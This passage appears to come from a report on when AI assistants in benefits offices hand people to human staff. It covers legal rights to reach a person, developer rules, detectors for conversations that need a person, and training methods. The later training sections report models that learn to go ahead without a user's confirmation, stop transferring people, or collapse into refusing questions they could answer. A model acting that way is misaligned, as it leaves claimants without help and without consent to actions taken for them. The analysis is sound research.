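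This rule is stronger than California's in one way, because it entitles the consumer to a person, not just a good-faith attempt to provide one. It also requires the person to use the same language as the information the consumer received before the contract, which would prevent a Creole speaker from being handed off to an English-only clerk. But it sets no time limit beyond the company's business hours. After the contract is signed, the right narrows to "justified cases", and the directive's preamble gives renewals and major difficulties as examples. Those examples make sense for benefits too, given how many people in Indiana lost theirs at renewal.

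When the law firm Covington & Burling reviewed the rules on its blog, Inside Privacy, the EU had no general right to talk to a person for ordinary shopping, though companies had to offer a quick and direct way to contact them. That may be changing. Wilson's *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* reports that shoppers will soon be able to ask for a person under new EU rules. Separately, EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes a broad consumer law that the European Commission proposed on November 11 and that Parliament and the member states have yet to consider. The proposed law covers how businesses treat consumers, so it would place no duties on a benefits office.

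Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, applies to public agencies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A benefits agency would usually rely on the third, where the authorising law must protect people's rights and interests but the article does not specify how.

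Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions, so it offers little help to someone stuck in a chat. When Norway's chatbot Frida told people how long a case would take, it made no decision about them, so the article gave them no right to a person. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that determine who is eligible for public benefits, but this doesn't guarantee human contact, because the official who oversees a system may never speak to a claimant.

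According to Elliott (2026), in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, Colorado's SB 26-189, which takes effect in January, also lets people request human review of a consequential automated decision that goes against them. The reviewer must be trained and able to overturn the decision, so an employee who could only approve the software's findings would not qualify.

### What binds American agencies

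US federal policy at first treated human contact and human review together. In October 2022 the White House published its non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The last of its five principles, on human alternatives, consideration and fallback, was that people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favour of a person where appropriate, and should have access to someone who can quickly consider and fix a problem.

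In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how federal agencies operate, issued a memo on agencies' use of AI that affected people's rights. Agencies had to provide human consideration and a remedy, and to let people opt out of AI-enabled decisions where practicable. OMB replaced the memo in April 2025 with M-25-21, which keeps human review and appeal for people affected by "high-impact" AI, where appropriate, but drops the opt-out. Agencies had a year to comply, and their chief AI officers can waive the requirements in particular cases.

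AI is high-impact under the memo if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. A program that cut off someone's disability payments would presumably qualify, but a chatbot that wrongly told the person to reapply probably wouldn't, although the result could be just as bad for them.

The 21st Century Integrated Digital Experience Act of 2018, an older law, deals with fallback more directly. It requires federal agencies to keep an accessible way to complete digital services in person, on paper or by other means for people who can't use the digital version. That would help someone whose phone is too old for an app. But an agency could comply by offering a paper form, so the law does not give people a right to talk to someone.

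Neither the memo nor the 2018 Act binds the state agencies that run SNAP, so claimants have to rely on the programme's own rules, which do have some force. In Holmes v. Knodell, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that Missouri's call centre waits violated SNAP law and the Americans with Disabilities Act. People could not get through to complete their interviews, and the state denied them benefits as a result. The claimants won because a failed handoff had deprived them of a benefit the law entitled them to, but the lawsuit took more than two years.

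The US federal government has also considered a rule for private companies. Elliott recounts that in 2024 the White House promised that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would start work on a rule letting customers reach a person by pressing a single button. The bureau never proposed the rule.

| Rule | What triggers it | What the person gets | Does it bind a benefits agency? |
|---|---|---|---|
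| AB 1609, California | A request | Contact, with a good-faith time limit | No |
| Directive 2023/2673, EU | A request while buying a financial service online | Contact | No |
| GDPR Article 22, EU | A significant decision made solely by software | Usually review | Yes |
| OMB memo M-25-21, US | High-impact AI | Review and appeal, where appropriate | Federal agencies only |

SNAP claimants have a legal right to a fair hearing, but in most states they have no specific right to have anyone answer the phone. From January, Californian shoppers can ask to talk to a person, but AB 1609 gives them no right to have that person reconsider anything.

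### What developers require of their models

Most agencies build their assistants on a language model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The organisation that deploys the model, which Anthropic calls the operator, writes standing instructions that the public normally doesn't see. These instructions can restrict the assistant to certain topics or ban it from mentioning certain things. The developers' rules limit what operators can instruct the assistant to do, and they apply even where no law does.

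In January 2026, Anthropic published the current constitution it uses to train its general-access Claude models. Under this constitution, Claude should treat an operator roughly like a fairly trusted employer and follow unusual restrictions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them, even an unstated one. Claude should give operators less benefit of the doubt when their instructions could do more harm.

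Operators cannot override some protections for users. Claude should tell people what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can seek help elsewhere. If someone's life is at risk, it should point them to emergency services or give basic safety information. It should not deceive people into thinking they are talking to a human, manipulate them against their interests, or take part in illegal action against them, including breaches of consumer protection law.

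OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Its 2025 editions set out a chain of command, with OpenAI's own fixed rules first, then instructions from the developer who builds the service, then the user's. A developer can limit what the assistant talks about, and the developer's instructions normally prevail over a user's requests. But a developer can't override OpenAI's fixed rules, which include trying to prevent imminent harm to people.

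### An agency that hides its phone number

An agency might instruct its assistant never to give out the phone number. The reason could be innocent, such as that the line is about to close or is only for certain claimants. The agency could also want to keep people online, as officials did in Robodebt when they left the compliance number off the letters. The model usually can't distinguish between these reasons.

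When Lorna asks why her case closed and the assistant has no access to her file, Anthropic's constitution requires it to tell her that it can't help with this, so she at least knows to stop asking. That is much better than giving her three general answers about renewals. But the assistant could comply without giving her the phone number, and telling her to look elsewhere without saying where is not a handoff. If the website also hides the number, she is no closer to reaching a person.

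She then asks whether the agency has a phone line at all. The assistant can decline to give the number, but it can't honestly tell her there isn't one. An operator can get Claude to withhold information more easily than it can get Claude to lie.

The rules give more protection to the mother who is afraid of her partner. If she describes a threat to her life, Claude should direct her to emergency services regardless of the instruction, and a model following OpenAI's rule on imminent harm should do much the same. Neither rule clearly covers the other problem in her message, that there is no food in the house. The police can't restore a food benefit, and hunger, though dangerous, seldom looks like an emergency in a single chat.

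The most difficult case is an appeal deadline that expires tomorrow. Nobody's life is in danger, but withholding the agency's phone number from a claimant could cost her months of payments. Since the constitution gives harmful instructions less benefit of the doubt, there is a good argument that Claude should give her the number if it knows it, or at least tell her about the deadline and any other way to appeal. A model could also reasonably conclude that the agency has decided how people should contact it. The constitution leaves this to judgment, so Claude might respond differently in two similar conversations.

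The law could settle some of these cases. A company covered by AB 1609 that sells online and has a customer service phone line must post the number clearly on its website, and it can't deny customers a way to ask for a person. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should refuse an instruction to ignore those requests, because following it would help the company break a consumer protection law. A state benefits agency could give the same instruction without breaking AB 1609, so its claimants would depend much more on the model's judgment.

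Developers' rules also can't create a connection to staff that the agency never built, because they only describe how a company intends its model to behave. Elliott describes how Amy Pollick asked PayPal for help after hackers emptied her account. Its AI assistant rightly told her that it couldn't process her request and offered her a person, but each of the four times she typed "Yes", it only repeated the offer.

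### Whether asking should be enough

Elliott uses Pollick's case to argue that anyone who wants to talk to a person should be able to. Pollick had lost $125 to theft, so laws about consequential automated decisions did not apply to her. If the right to reach a person depends on a request rather than on the importance of a decision, the person with the problem can judge whether it matters, and nobody has to classify it first.

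This argument seems even stronger for benefits than for PayPal. Lorna can ask for a person in one sentence, but a lawyer might need weeks to find out whether software "decided" to close her case or a clerk did after nobody scanned the post.

The usual objection is that staff time is scarce, but that is more a reason to manage the queue than to refuse the request. Reason Foundation objects instead that a rule about humans will become outdated as software improves. It would have the law require companies to resolve people's problems effectively, whether by human or machine. This argument has some merit, because if an assistant could find Lorna's form and restore her payments that evening, a call the next morning would be a poor substitute.

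Whether a problem was resolved is hard to verify, because the organisation being judged usually holds the records. Social Security, for example, surveyed only callers who had spoken to an employee. A request for a person is much easier to verify. Better software also makes the right to a person cheaper to honour, since fewer people will ask for one.

The stronger criticism of a right modelled on AB 1609 is that it might help claimants very little. New York's WIC applicants could reach live agents who had no access to their cases, and an agency could meet a 15-minute limit by connecting callers to similar agents. A version for public benefits would have to require that the person who answers can open the claimant's file and send a disputed decision to someone with the power to change it.

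A handoff requirement would also need to cover times when no one answers. Legislators could provide that a claimant's request for a person, if made before an appeal deadline, pauses that deadline until the agency responds. The assistant already has a record of when she asked. She would then keep her right to appeal even if the handoff failed, and the agency would have a reason to call her back.

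## How software detects that a conversation needs a person

A right to reach a human on request helps only the people who ask. To help others, an agency needs a detector, a program that reads the conversation as it happens and estimates whether the person needs a human.

### The signals and who they miss

A detector can use at least seven signals, and each of them misses somebody.

| Signal | Example | Who it misses |
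|---|---|---|
| Explicit request | "Can I talk to someone?" | People who don't know they can ask |
| Repeated question | A man asks three times why his payment stopped | People who leave after the first bad answer |
| Rejected answer | "I already sent that form" | People who believe a wrong answer |
| Frustration | Insults or complaints | People who stay polite or give up |
| Topic and stakes | An appeal deadline, a violent partner | People who leave out the important fact |
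| Low confidence | The assistant can't tell which notice the person means | People who get a wrong answer from a confident assistant |
| Silence or leaving | The person stops replying | People who leave believing the problem is solved |

Explicit requests are the easiest to recognise, but some systems don't act on them immediately. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer service agent that keeps a running record of clarifications and requests for a human. Fixed rules then determine whether a handoff is appropriate. Looking at more than one message stops a stray word, such as "agent" in a question about a letting agent, from triggering a transfer. In a benefits office, though, people should never have to repeat a clear request.

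Repeated questions are hard to count because a message can repeat a request and also add something new. *SCOPE* tests a policy under which a person should get a human after raising the same unresolved request three times. "That didn't work" counts as a repeat, and so does the same request with more urgency. A new question or a fact that changes the situation doesn't count. In one example, a customer wants a refund for a blender that hasn't arrived, then reports that somebody has signed for it. The second message repeats the demand but also changes the problem from a late parcel to a disputed delivery. Under this policy, Lorna's message that she posted her form three weeks ago might not count either, although it is the clearest sign that she needs a person.

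Software that looks only for angry words can miss most frustrated callers. *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues, 2024) examined 555 conversations from a week's use of a live system that booked appointments and directed callers. The company's existing detector searched for insults, swearing and negative words. All of its flags were right, but it found only 1% of the frustrated callers. Callers used about three words at a time and often showed frustration by repeating themselves. Software that rated the mood of the whole conversation found 92% of the frustrated callers, but only 34% of its flags were right, partly because the system's own apologies made ordinary conversations look negative.

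People also find it hard to tell when someone is frustrated. Three experts labelled the same conversations and agreed only moderately about who was frustrated. A detector that responds only to anger will also tend to act late, which went badly for Alibaba's customers.

Topic and stakes can justify a handoff from the first message, such as when someone wants to appeal. A model's low confidence is a less dependable signal because the confidence threshold for handing off varies widely between models. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found a 25-percentage-point gap in this threshold between two sizes of the same model, so an agency that upgrades its model would need to check this signal again.

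Silence is the most ambiguous signal. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing failed conversations, treats an abrupt exit as strong evidence of dissatisfaction and a sudden change of subject as a possible sign that the user gave up. The agent in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* instead resets its record when the conversation moves to a new situation, so that trouble with one problem doesn't count towards another. But this could also erase the record of a claimant who asks twice about a lost form, gives up and asks for the office's opening hours.

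Combining signals helps only if weak ones can add up. *TRACE* multiplies each signal's weight by the software's confidence in it, takes the highest result, and selects the conversation for diagnosis if that result is at least 0.7. Because it takes the maximum instead of a sum, even five signals with a weight of 0.5 can't reach 0.7. That may be sensible for choosing conversations to study, but a handoff detector that worked this way would miss someone who rephrases a question, changes the subject and goes quiet, if each of these signals had a medium weight.

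### Predicting handoffs message by message

Researchers made handoff detection a standard prediction task shortly before modern language models arrived. *Time to Transfer* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2020) used 7,500 chatbot conversations from clothing and makeup sellers on Taobao. Five experts labeled every message "normal" or "transferable", meaning the conversation should go to a human at that point. They labeled messages transferable for explicit requests, unsatisfactory answers and negative emotion, and sometimes for repetition. A second expert checked at least half the conversations, and agreement was high.

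Their model reads a conversation in three steps:

1. It turns each message into a list of numbers representing the words, their order and grammar, and the emotional tone. Rare words get extra weight, because they often make a message harder for the chatbot or the customer to understand.
2. It compares the message with every earlier one, which exposes repeated questions and repeated answers.
3. It passes the result through a network that carries information forward from message to message, and produces a probability that the conversation should go to a human now.

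The comparison with earlier messages mattered more than emotional tone. Removing emotional tone lowered the model's F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall, by 1 point on clothing chats and 3.6 on makeup chats. Removing the comparison lowered it by 3.5 and 5.5 points.

F1 treats a transfer one message early as a complete mistake, although the customer might not mind at all. Liu and colleagues therefore designed a score that gives partial credit. If a flag is *Δ* messages away from the nearest one that the experts marked, and *T* is the chosen tolerance, the flag scores:

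exp(−*Δ*² / 2*T*²)

A flag on the right message scores 1. A flag one message away scores 0.61 with a tolerance of 1, 0.88 with a tolerance of 2, and 0.95 with a tolerance of 3. The conversation's score is the average over all the flags. If the conversation didn't need a human, the model scores 1 for flagging nothing and 0 for flagging anything.

An extra setting penalises late transfers more than early ones, or the reverse. With a tolerance of 2 and this setting at 0.5 in the customer's favour, a transfer one message early scores 0.92 and a transfer one message late scores 0.78. A benefits agency would probably want to favour early transfers, as long as its phone line works.

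The score averages only over the messages that the model flags, so it doesn't penalise a model for missing other messages that the experts marked. This flaw matters for users who don't ask for a person. In one conversation from the paper, the experts marked the seventh, ninth and twelfth messages. The seventh was a long, unhelpful answer about a promotion, and in the twelfth the customer asked, "Is any human here?" A model that flagged only the twelfth would get a perfect score, even though it had waited for the customer to ask.

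In *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2021) trained one model to predict both the handoff and the customer's final rating of the conversation. An annoyed customer is more likely to need a human and to leave a bad rating, so the two tasks share information. A chatbot can stay polite while giving useless answers, so the model uses only the customer's apparent satisfaction to help predict a handoff. Its F1 score was 69.2 on clothing chats and 65.9 on makeup chats, compared with 66.7 and 61.1 for the 2020 model. It also predicted the right rating, out of three levels, about 80% of the time.

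Conversations tended to get lower ratings when the need for a human arose later. This fits the Alibaba results but doesn't show that delay caused the low ratings, since customers are also more likely to remember a problem near the end of a conversation when they rate it. *Causal Inference for Chatting Handoff* (2022) argued that most earlier methods neglected the customer's changing state and the cost of human time. Its model tracks the customer's mood to correct its handoff predictions.

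### What language models have changed

An agency can now build a detector by describing in ordinary words what the software should look for, instead of collecting thousands of labelled conversations. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a description of frustration and the full conversation. The model found 96% of the frustrated callers, and 74% of its flags were right. It did much worse when it read only the caller's last message.

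The instructions need testing, though. When the researchers added two examples to the same prompt, precision rose to 92% but recall fell to 66%. In a benefits office, a change like this could leave many more people without help, while staff would notice only that the transfers they received made more sense.

Breaking a policy into parts also helps. *SCOPE* turns the rule about three repeated requests into two narrow questions: whether the user repeated a request often enough, and whether the assistant's last reply connected them to a human. Ordinary code then checks that the two answers match. Gemini 3.5 Flash judged 69% of test conversations correctly when it read the policy directly, and 95% with *SCOPE*'s program. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, judged 89% correctly without a program. The program can also run on much cheaper models, which helps when a detector has to check every conversation.

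Specialised training can still be useful. *What You Say Versus When You Say It* (Castellanos, Daw and Yom-Tov, 2026) tested software that predicts when a customer service chat is really over. A small model trained on labelled chats beat larger language models that were given only instructions. The newest models might close this gap, but an agency with well-labelled chats should try training a model on them.

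No model can detect a need that leaves no trace in the text. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used labels from the users themselves, who reported dissatisfaction in 17.8% of cases in the English data. The researchers scored detectors by their precision, averaged over every level of recall. Flagging at random would score 17.8%. The best detector scored about 33%, so most of its flags would be wrong at a typical setting. Comparing each message with the user's previous one seemed to help, which makes sense because a short reply means more from someone who has been writing paragraphs.

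### NatWest's separate detector

*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, May 2026) describes the UK bank NatWest's assistant for people reporting fraud, scams and disputed payments. One language model asks questions and sorts the case. A separate model, the "digression agent", checks for reasons to end the automated chat, such as a customer who wants to leave or shows signs of vulnerability. It then guides the customer to another channel, such as a specialist team's direct phone line.

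It is a good idea to have a second model, with no questions to finish, detect when a conversation needs a person. The model asking the questions has instructions to finish them, which could lead it to ask a distressed customer for one more transaction date.

NatWest reports precision and recall above 90% in all the main handoff scenarios, measured on a set of trigger phrases. These are probably easier to recognise than what many customers would write. For example, "I can't cope with this" is a fairly clear sign of vulnerability, but a widow's mention that her husband always dealt with the bank is a much fainter one. Atreya and colleagues conclude that the system keeps missed and unnecessary handoffs low, but they give no results from live conversations.

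In other tests, the team asked experts and a language model to rate conversations on several yes-or-no questions. The two agreed 79% to 92% of the time on objective matters such as factual accuracy, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration, where coin tosses would produce 50% agreement. The team suggests that emotionally sensitive cases may need human checks.

The assistant also blocks messages that aren't in English. This is a security measure, and the team's testers included non-English prompts in their attacks. But the filter could also block a customer who describes a scam in Polish, and the paper mentions no handoff for people whose messages it blocks. A benefits agency should treat an unsupported language as a reason to offer staff with an interpreter, because it's clear from the first message that the assistant can't serve that person.

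### When few people need a human

When few people need a handoff, many of a detector's flags can be wrong, as with software that guesses at disability. Suppose 10,000 people use an agency's assistant and 500 of them need a person. A detector flags 90% of those 500 and 5% of the other 9,500. It finds 450 people who need a handoff, misses 50 and raises 475 false alarms, so about 49% of its 925 flags are right. Even a small error rate among people who don't need a handoff produces many false alarms, because they outnumber those who do by 19 to 1.

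Research tests usually contain a much higher share of people in need. More than 90% of the conversations in *Time to Transfer* included a point where a human should take over. In *SCOPE*'s test, half did, and about a third of the callers in Hernandez Caralt and colleagues' study were frustrated. The table shows how different detectors would perform on the same 10,000 people.

| Detector | People found | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
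|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 10% | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| Catches 96%, wrongly flags 17% | 480 | 1,615 | 23% |

The last row treats frustration as equivalent to needing a person and uses GPT-4o's error rates for detecting frustration. Its precision falls from 74% to 23% only because the need is rarer. The middle row assumes a detector that had 90% precision and recall on a test in which half the messages called for a handoff. NatWest doesn't report that share for its own test, so its detector's precision with real customers could be higher or lower than the middle row shows.

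A detector whose flags are mostly wrong can still be worth using. At the earlier example's costs of $20 per handoff and $400 per unmet need, the first detector's 925 handoffs cost $18,500 and prevent up to $180,000 in losses, provided that the phone line works and staff can solve the problems. The difficulty is staffing the calls, which take about 154 hours at ten minutes each, compared with 83 hours for the 500 people who need help. If the agency has only 83 hours of clerk time, the false alarms will delay the people who need help.

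Here too, the agency can limit the harm by offering flagged users a person instead of transferring them automatically. When the topic is an appeal deadline or a threat of violence, a direct transfer is safer, because hesitating over an offer may do more harm than taking ten minutes of a clerk's time unnecessarily.

Flags will also become less reliable as assistants improve, even if the detector stays the same. If a better assistant reduced the number of people who need a human from 500 to 100, the first detector would find 90 of them and raise 495 false alarms, so only 15% of its flags would be right. Staff might start to ignore the flags, even though those 90 people would need help as much as before.

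### Why past transfers make poor labels

The easiest way to train a detector is to use the agency's own records. Engineers label every conversation that ended in a transfer as one that needed a person, and every other conversation as one that didn't. But most past transfers happened because someone asked or complained, so conversations in which people simply gave up are labeled as not needing a person. The containment rate has the same flaw, because it counts those conversations as successes.

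Suppose 500 people needed a human. Of these, 300 kept asking until they got one and 200 left quietly, so the records label only the 300 as needing a person. A detector trained on these records might find 270 of the 300 and none of the 200. Tested against the same records, it would appear to catch 90% of the people in need, when it caught 54%. A more powerful model wouldn't fix this, because it would learn from the same wrong labels.

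People who leave quietly also differ from those who complain, and probably include many with severe cognitive impairment. Opening hours distort the records too. If staff work only during the day, no conversation at nine in the evening can end in a transfer, so the detector may learn that people who write in the evening don't need one. Once the agency starts using the detector, its flags determine which conversations are transferred, and retraining on those transfers repeats the original mistake.

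Hernandez Caralt and colleagues paid experts to read and label the conversations rather than using hang-ups and requests for an operator as labels, because frustrated people may carry on and others may hang up for unrelated reasons. Expert labels are better because a reader can mark a bad answer even when the customer doesn't object. But a reader who doesn't know the benefit rules may miss the error when an assistant wrongly tells a claimant to reapply and she thanks it. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) uses the term "invisible failure" for a wrong or inadequate answer that the user doesn't notice or react to.

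### Finding people who give up quietly

Researchers can find some of the missing people by looking closely at how conversations end. Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers*, studied a US telecoms company whose customers could type their question while waiting for a human agent. In 24.4% of conversations, the agent eventually replied and the customer wrote nothing more. The company's records couldn't show whether these customers had read the answer and left satisfied or had left before it arrived.

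The researchers built software to distinguish the two using the text and other details. It classed about half of these customers as having left before the agent replied, and this group made up 71.3% of everyone who abandoned the queue. As far as the researchers know, companies count all such customers as served. These people were waiting for a human, so the percentages don't apply to people who give up on a chatbot, but an agency's records could also count people who gave up as served. The paper also cites an estimate, based on how long calls lasted, that 17% of callers abandon an automated phone menu. An agency could make the same kind of estimate from records it already has.

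Another method starts with a few confirmed failures and estimates how many similar ones are hidden among the unlabelled cases. Castellanos, Daw and Yom-Tov had about 70,000 chats between a food delivery company's staff and its customers, but no customer identifiers. They looked for people who came back within an hour and said that the system had cut them off, then matched each one by hand to an earlier chat. From the 96 cases they confirmed this way, they estimated that the company had closed 19% of chats too early. If the estimate is right, counting only known failures would miss most of them. But all 96 cases involved people who came back and complained, so the method could still miss people who would never do so, if their conversations looked different.

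Researchers can also label a conversation as failed when the person leaves. *Hanging in the Balance* (2025) studies Crisis Text Line, a US service where people in a mental health crisis text a counsellor. It treats a conversation as unsuccessful if the person disengages, whether or not they complained, and looks for the moments that mattered most to that outcome. Leaving is weaker evidence of failure in a benefits chat, because someone who wanted a deposit date may close the window as soon as they get it.

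A benefits agency has better evidence than any of these researchers had, because it often knows what happened after the conversation. If a claimant logs in, the agency can check whether her payments restarted, whether she filed an unnecessary new application, and whether she visited an office the next day. Engineers could label her conversation by that outcome instead of by how the conversation ended. The agency would need to strictly limit who can see the linked records. Some people would also lose their benefits for reasons no handoff could have changed, so a caseworker should check a sample of the labels.

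Anonymous services can't link a chat to a case, but they can survey a sample of users, as Social Security could, or offer to connect some unflagged users to a person and see who accepts. The samples need to be large. In the first example, 50 of the 9,075 unflagged conversations were misses, so checking 200 at random would find about one. Staff would find more by focusing on conversations that stopped just after an unanswered question, as long as they also checked some that seemed to end well.

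## How models can be trained to hand off

Besides adding a detector to an assistant, an agency can train the assistant itself to hand people off. It first needs to know how readily the assistant already does so.

### The thresholds that models start with

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this in eight models, two from each of four families. Each model predicted decisions real people had made: whether a hotel guest kept a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers judged a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred.

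The test has two turns. In the first, the model reads the case and a hint, for example that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700, and makes a prediction. The hint indicates how reliable that prediction is likely to be. In the second turn, the model sees its prediction and either acts on it or passes the case to a human. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied the hint to estimate the accuracy at which each model hands off half of its cases, which they call the model's implicit threshold.

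| Family | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | mini: 53% | nano: 91% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9B: 56% | 397B: 81% |
| Mistral | Small 24B: 85% | Mixtral 8x7B: over 100% |
| Llama | 4 Maverick: 92% | 3.3 70B: over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means the model would hand off most cases even if the hint implied it was certain to be right. With an 80% chance of being right, GPT-5-mini would usually act, while GPT-5-nano would usually hand off. The larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, but the larger GPT-5 model is less cautious than its smaller counterpart, so size does not predict caution in these pairs.

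The researchers then removed the hint. Without it, a model's handoff rate roughly indicated its estimate of its own accuracy. Models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). Averages can hide these errors. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were 38 points too low on one type of loan case and 27 points too high on one type of comment.

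This method assumes that a model treats a stated 80% the same as its own estimate of 80%, which may not be true. The eight models are also well behind today's best, so an agency should copy the test but ignore the numbers.

### Stating the costs, reasoning and fine-tuning

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next tried to move two of the models to a threshold of 75%, which is correct when an error is four times as bad as a handoff. The table shows how often each model made the better choice by that measure.

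| Remedy | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| State the costs in the prompt | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Allow more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone did not help Qwen because it made the model's predictions more accurate but also made it hand off less often. Even with both remedies, GPT-5-mini got about one decision in eight wrong.

The last remedy was fine-tuning, which means further training, on example answers that showed the reasoning step by step. For example, if the hint implies 70% accuracy, the error rate is 30%. Multiplying that by a cost ratio of 4 gives 1.2, which is more than the handoff cost of 1, so the model should hand off. After this training, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly every time in 11 of 12 combinations of task and wording, and 98.3% of the time in the other. It scored 100% even on the film task, which it had not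 trained on.

But the prompt still supplied the accuracy figure. When the researchers removed it, the score on the two tasks they retested fell to about 84%. The model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly.

Even 84% overstates how well the model decides when to hand off. The test used six cost ratios from 2 to 50. At every ratio from 8 upwards, a made-up accuracy estimate of 80% leads to a handoff, which is usually right whatever the true accuracy is. At a ratio of 4, where the true accuracy matters most, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

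The fine-tuned model had therefore learned the rule but not how to judge its own reliability. The rule is simple enough for an agency to write as one line of ordinary code. When Lorna asks about her payment, her question comes with no hint of how reliable the assistant's answer will be. The agency could supply a rough hint by having staff check past answers. If the assistant was right on 78% of questions about missing forms, the prompt could include that figure. But 78% would be an average over everyone who asked about a missing form, and the assistant is much less likely to answer Lorna correctly because she has already posted hers.

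### Practising on simulated users

A model can get better at judging individual cases by learning from how whole conversations turn out. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, each attempt gets a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An agency shouldn't run these experiments on people waiting for food money, so developers have a second language model play the member of the public.

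In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models this way at the Chinese company Meituan. GPT-4o played the customer in 165 retail and airline tasks. The model attempted each task eight times, with up to 30 turns per attempt and a working database. An attempt scored 1 if the model completed the task within the rules and 0 otherwise. This training, together with some preliminary fine-tuning, raised the largest model's success rate on a related benchmark from 50.2% to 67.3% for retail and from 23.5% to 45.4% for airlines.

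The original scoring also required the model to tell the customer certain facts, but Zhao and colleagues dropped this requirement because it interfered with learning to use the tools. The choice makes sense for a shop, where the refund matters most. A benefits assistant trained this way could get full marks for updating a claimant's record even if it never mentioned their deadline.

Simulated users also tend to be too helpful. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made them less helpful by replacing some of their sentences with the word "inaudible" before the model saw them. A small model trained without these replacements succeeded on retail tasks 53.9% of the time when tested without them, but only 41.2% of the time when each sentence had a 40% chance of being replaced.

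Training with unclear users did not improve the success rate, which was 39.2%. On a set of booking tasks, telling the model that replies might be incomplete made it ask questions five times as often when a sentence was missing, but had almost no effect on success. A bonus for repairing misunderstandings didn't help either, because different attempts usually received the same bonus.

Having the model write a hidden note before each action did help. The note records what the task needs, what is missing and how the model is trying to fill the gap. Training then compares attempts that reached the same situation, so the model gets more credit for asking for a missing date than for booking without it. On booking tasks where users were unclear, the success rate was 81.5%, compared with 74.8% for the ordinary method, though each figure comes from a single training run.

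A note like this would suit a benefits assistant. In Lorna's case, only a caseworker can find out what happened to her form, and a missing fact that no question or lookup can supply is a good reason for a handoff. But when a claimant doesn't mention a violent partner, the model has no sign, like the word "inaudible", that something is missing.

### Why a reward for finished tasks discourages handoffs

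Suppose a simulated claimant asks why her payment stopped, and the assistant makes eight attempts at the conversation. It hands off in two of them. In the other six it carries on, and twice it manages to fix the problem. With a reward of 1 for a finished task and 0 for anything else, training proceeds as follows:

1. The average score is 2 out of 8, or 0.25. Training makes attempts above the average more likely and attempts below it less likely.
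2. The two successes are 0.75 above the average. The two handoffs are 0.25 below it, exactly like the four failures.
3. Carrying on earned 0.33 on average and handing off earned nothing, so the assistant becomes more likely to carry on.
4. In another case, only a caseworker can help. All eight attempts score 0 whether the assistant hands off or bluffs, so training learns nothing from them.
5. The habit of carrying on, learned from the solvable cases, then spreads to the unsolvable ones.

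The models in *MUA-RL* used their "Transfer to Human Agent" tool less and less as training went on. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training reduced the use of tools that contribute little to finishing a task. The decline is what the steps above predict, but it doesn't prove that the models stopped making handoffs people needed. Calculator use fell too, and some of the lost transfers may have been unnecessary.

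A reward for results can also teach a model to skip safeguards. Bao and colleagues used retail tasks that scored only the final state of the database. When the customer's "yes" got lost, the untrained model asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training with clear users, it went ahead 78% of the time. A benefits assistant with this habit might file a new application for Lorna before she agreed to it.

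### Why a reward for handing off can teach a model to give up

If a developer scored any transfer as highly as a finished task, the assistant could get full marks by transferring everyone in its first message. Lowering the reward for a transfer to half the reward for a finished task would only partly fix this. The assistant would still score best by handing off whenever its chance of finishing was below 50%, even if no human could help.

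Penalising mistakes is a better approach. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −λ, and handing off scores 0. Answering then scores higher on average than handing off only if the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is the handoff threshold in another form. A penalty of 3 gives a threshold of 75%, and a penalty of 19 gives 95%. *TIAR* (2026) notes that the common choice of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, which is far too low for a benefits office.

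Even with the right penalty, training can fail badly. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn to abstain, or decline to answer. A model that answers nearly everything at first loses points on average, so training makes it less likely to answer in general, including questions it would have got right. As answers become rare, the model has fewer chances to learn that some of them earn points.

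Developers usually add a force that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour. Che and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that this force fades along with the reward's influence. Both are multiplied by *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the chance of answering. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so a model that rarely answers gets stuck. Meanwhile, its average score rises from below zero to zero, which looks like progress on a chart. In one experiment, a small language model took fewer than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve. *KARL* (2026) reports a similar collapse, after which every attempt is a refusal with the same score and learning stops.

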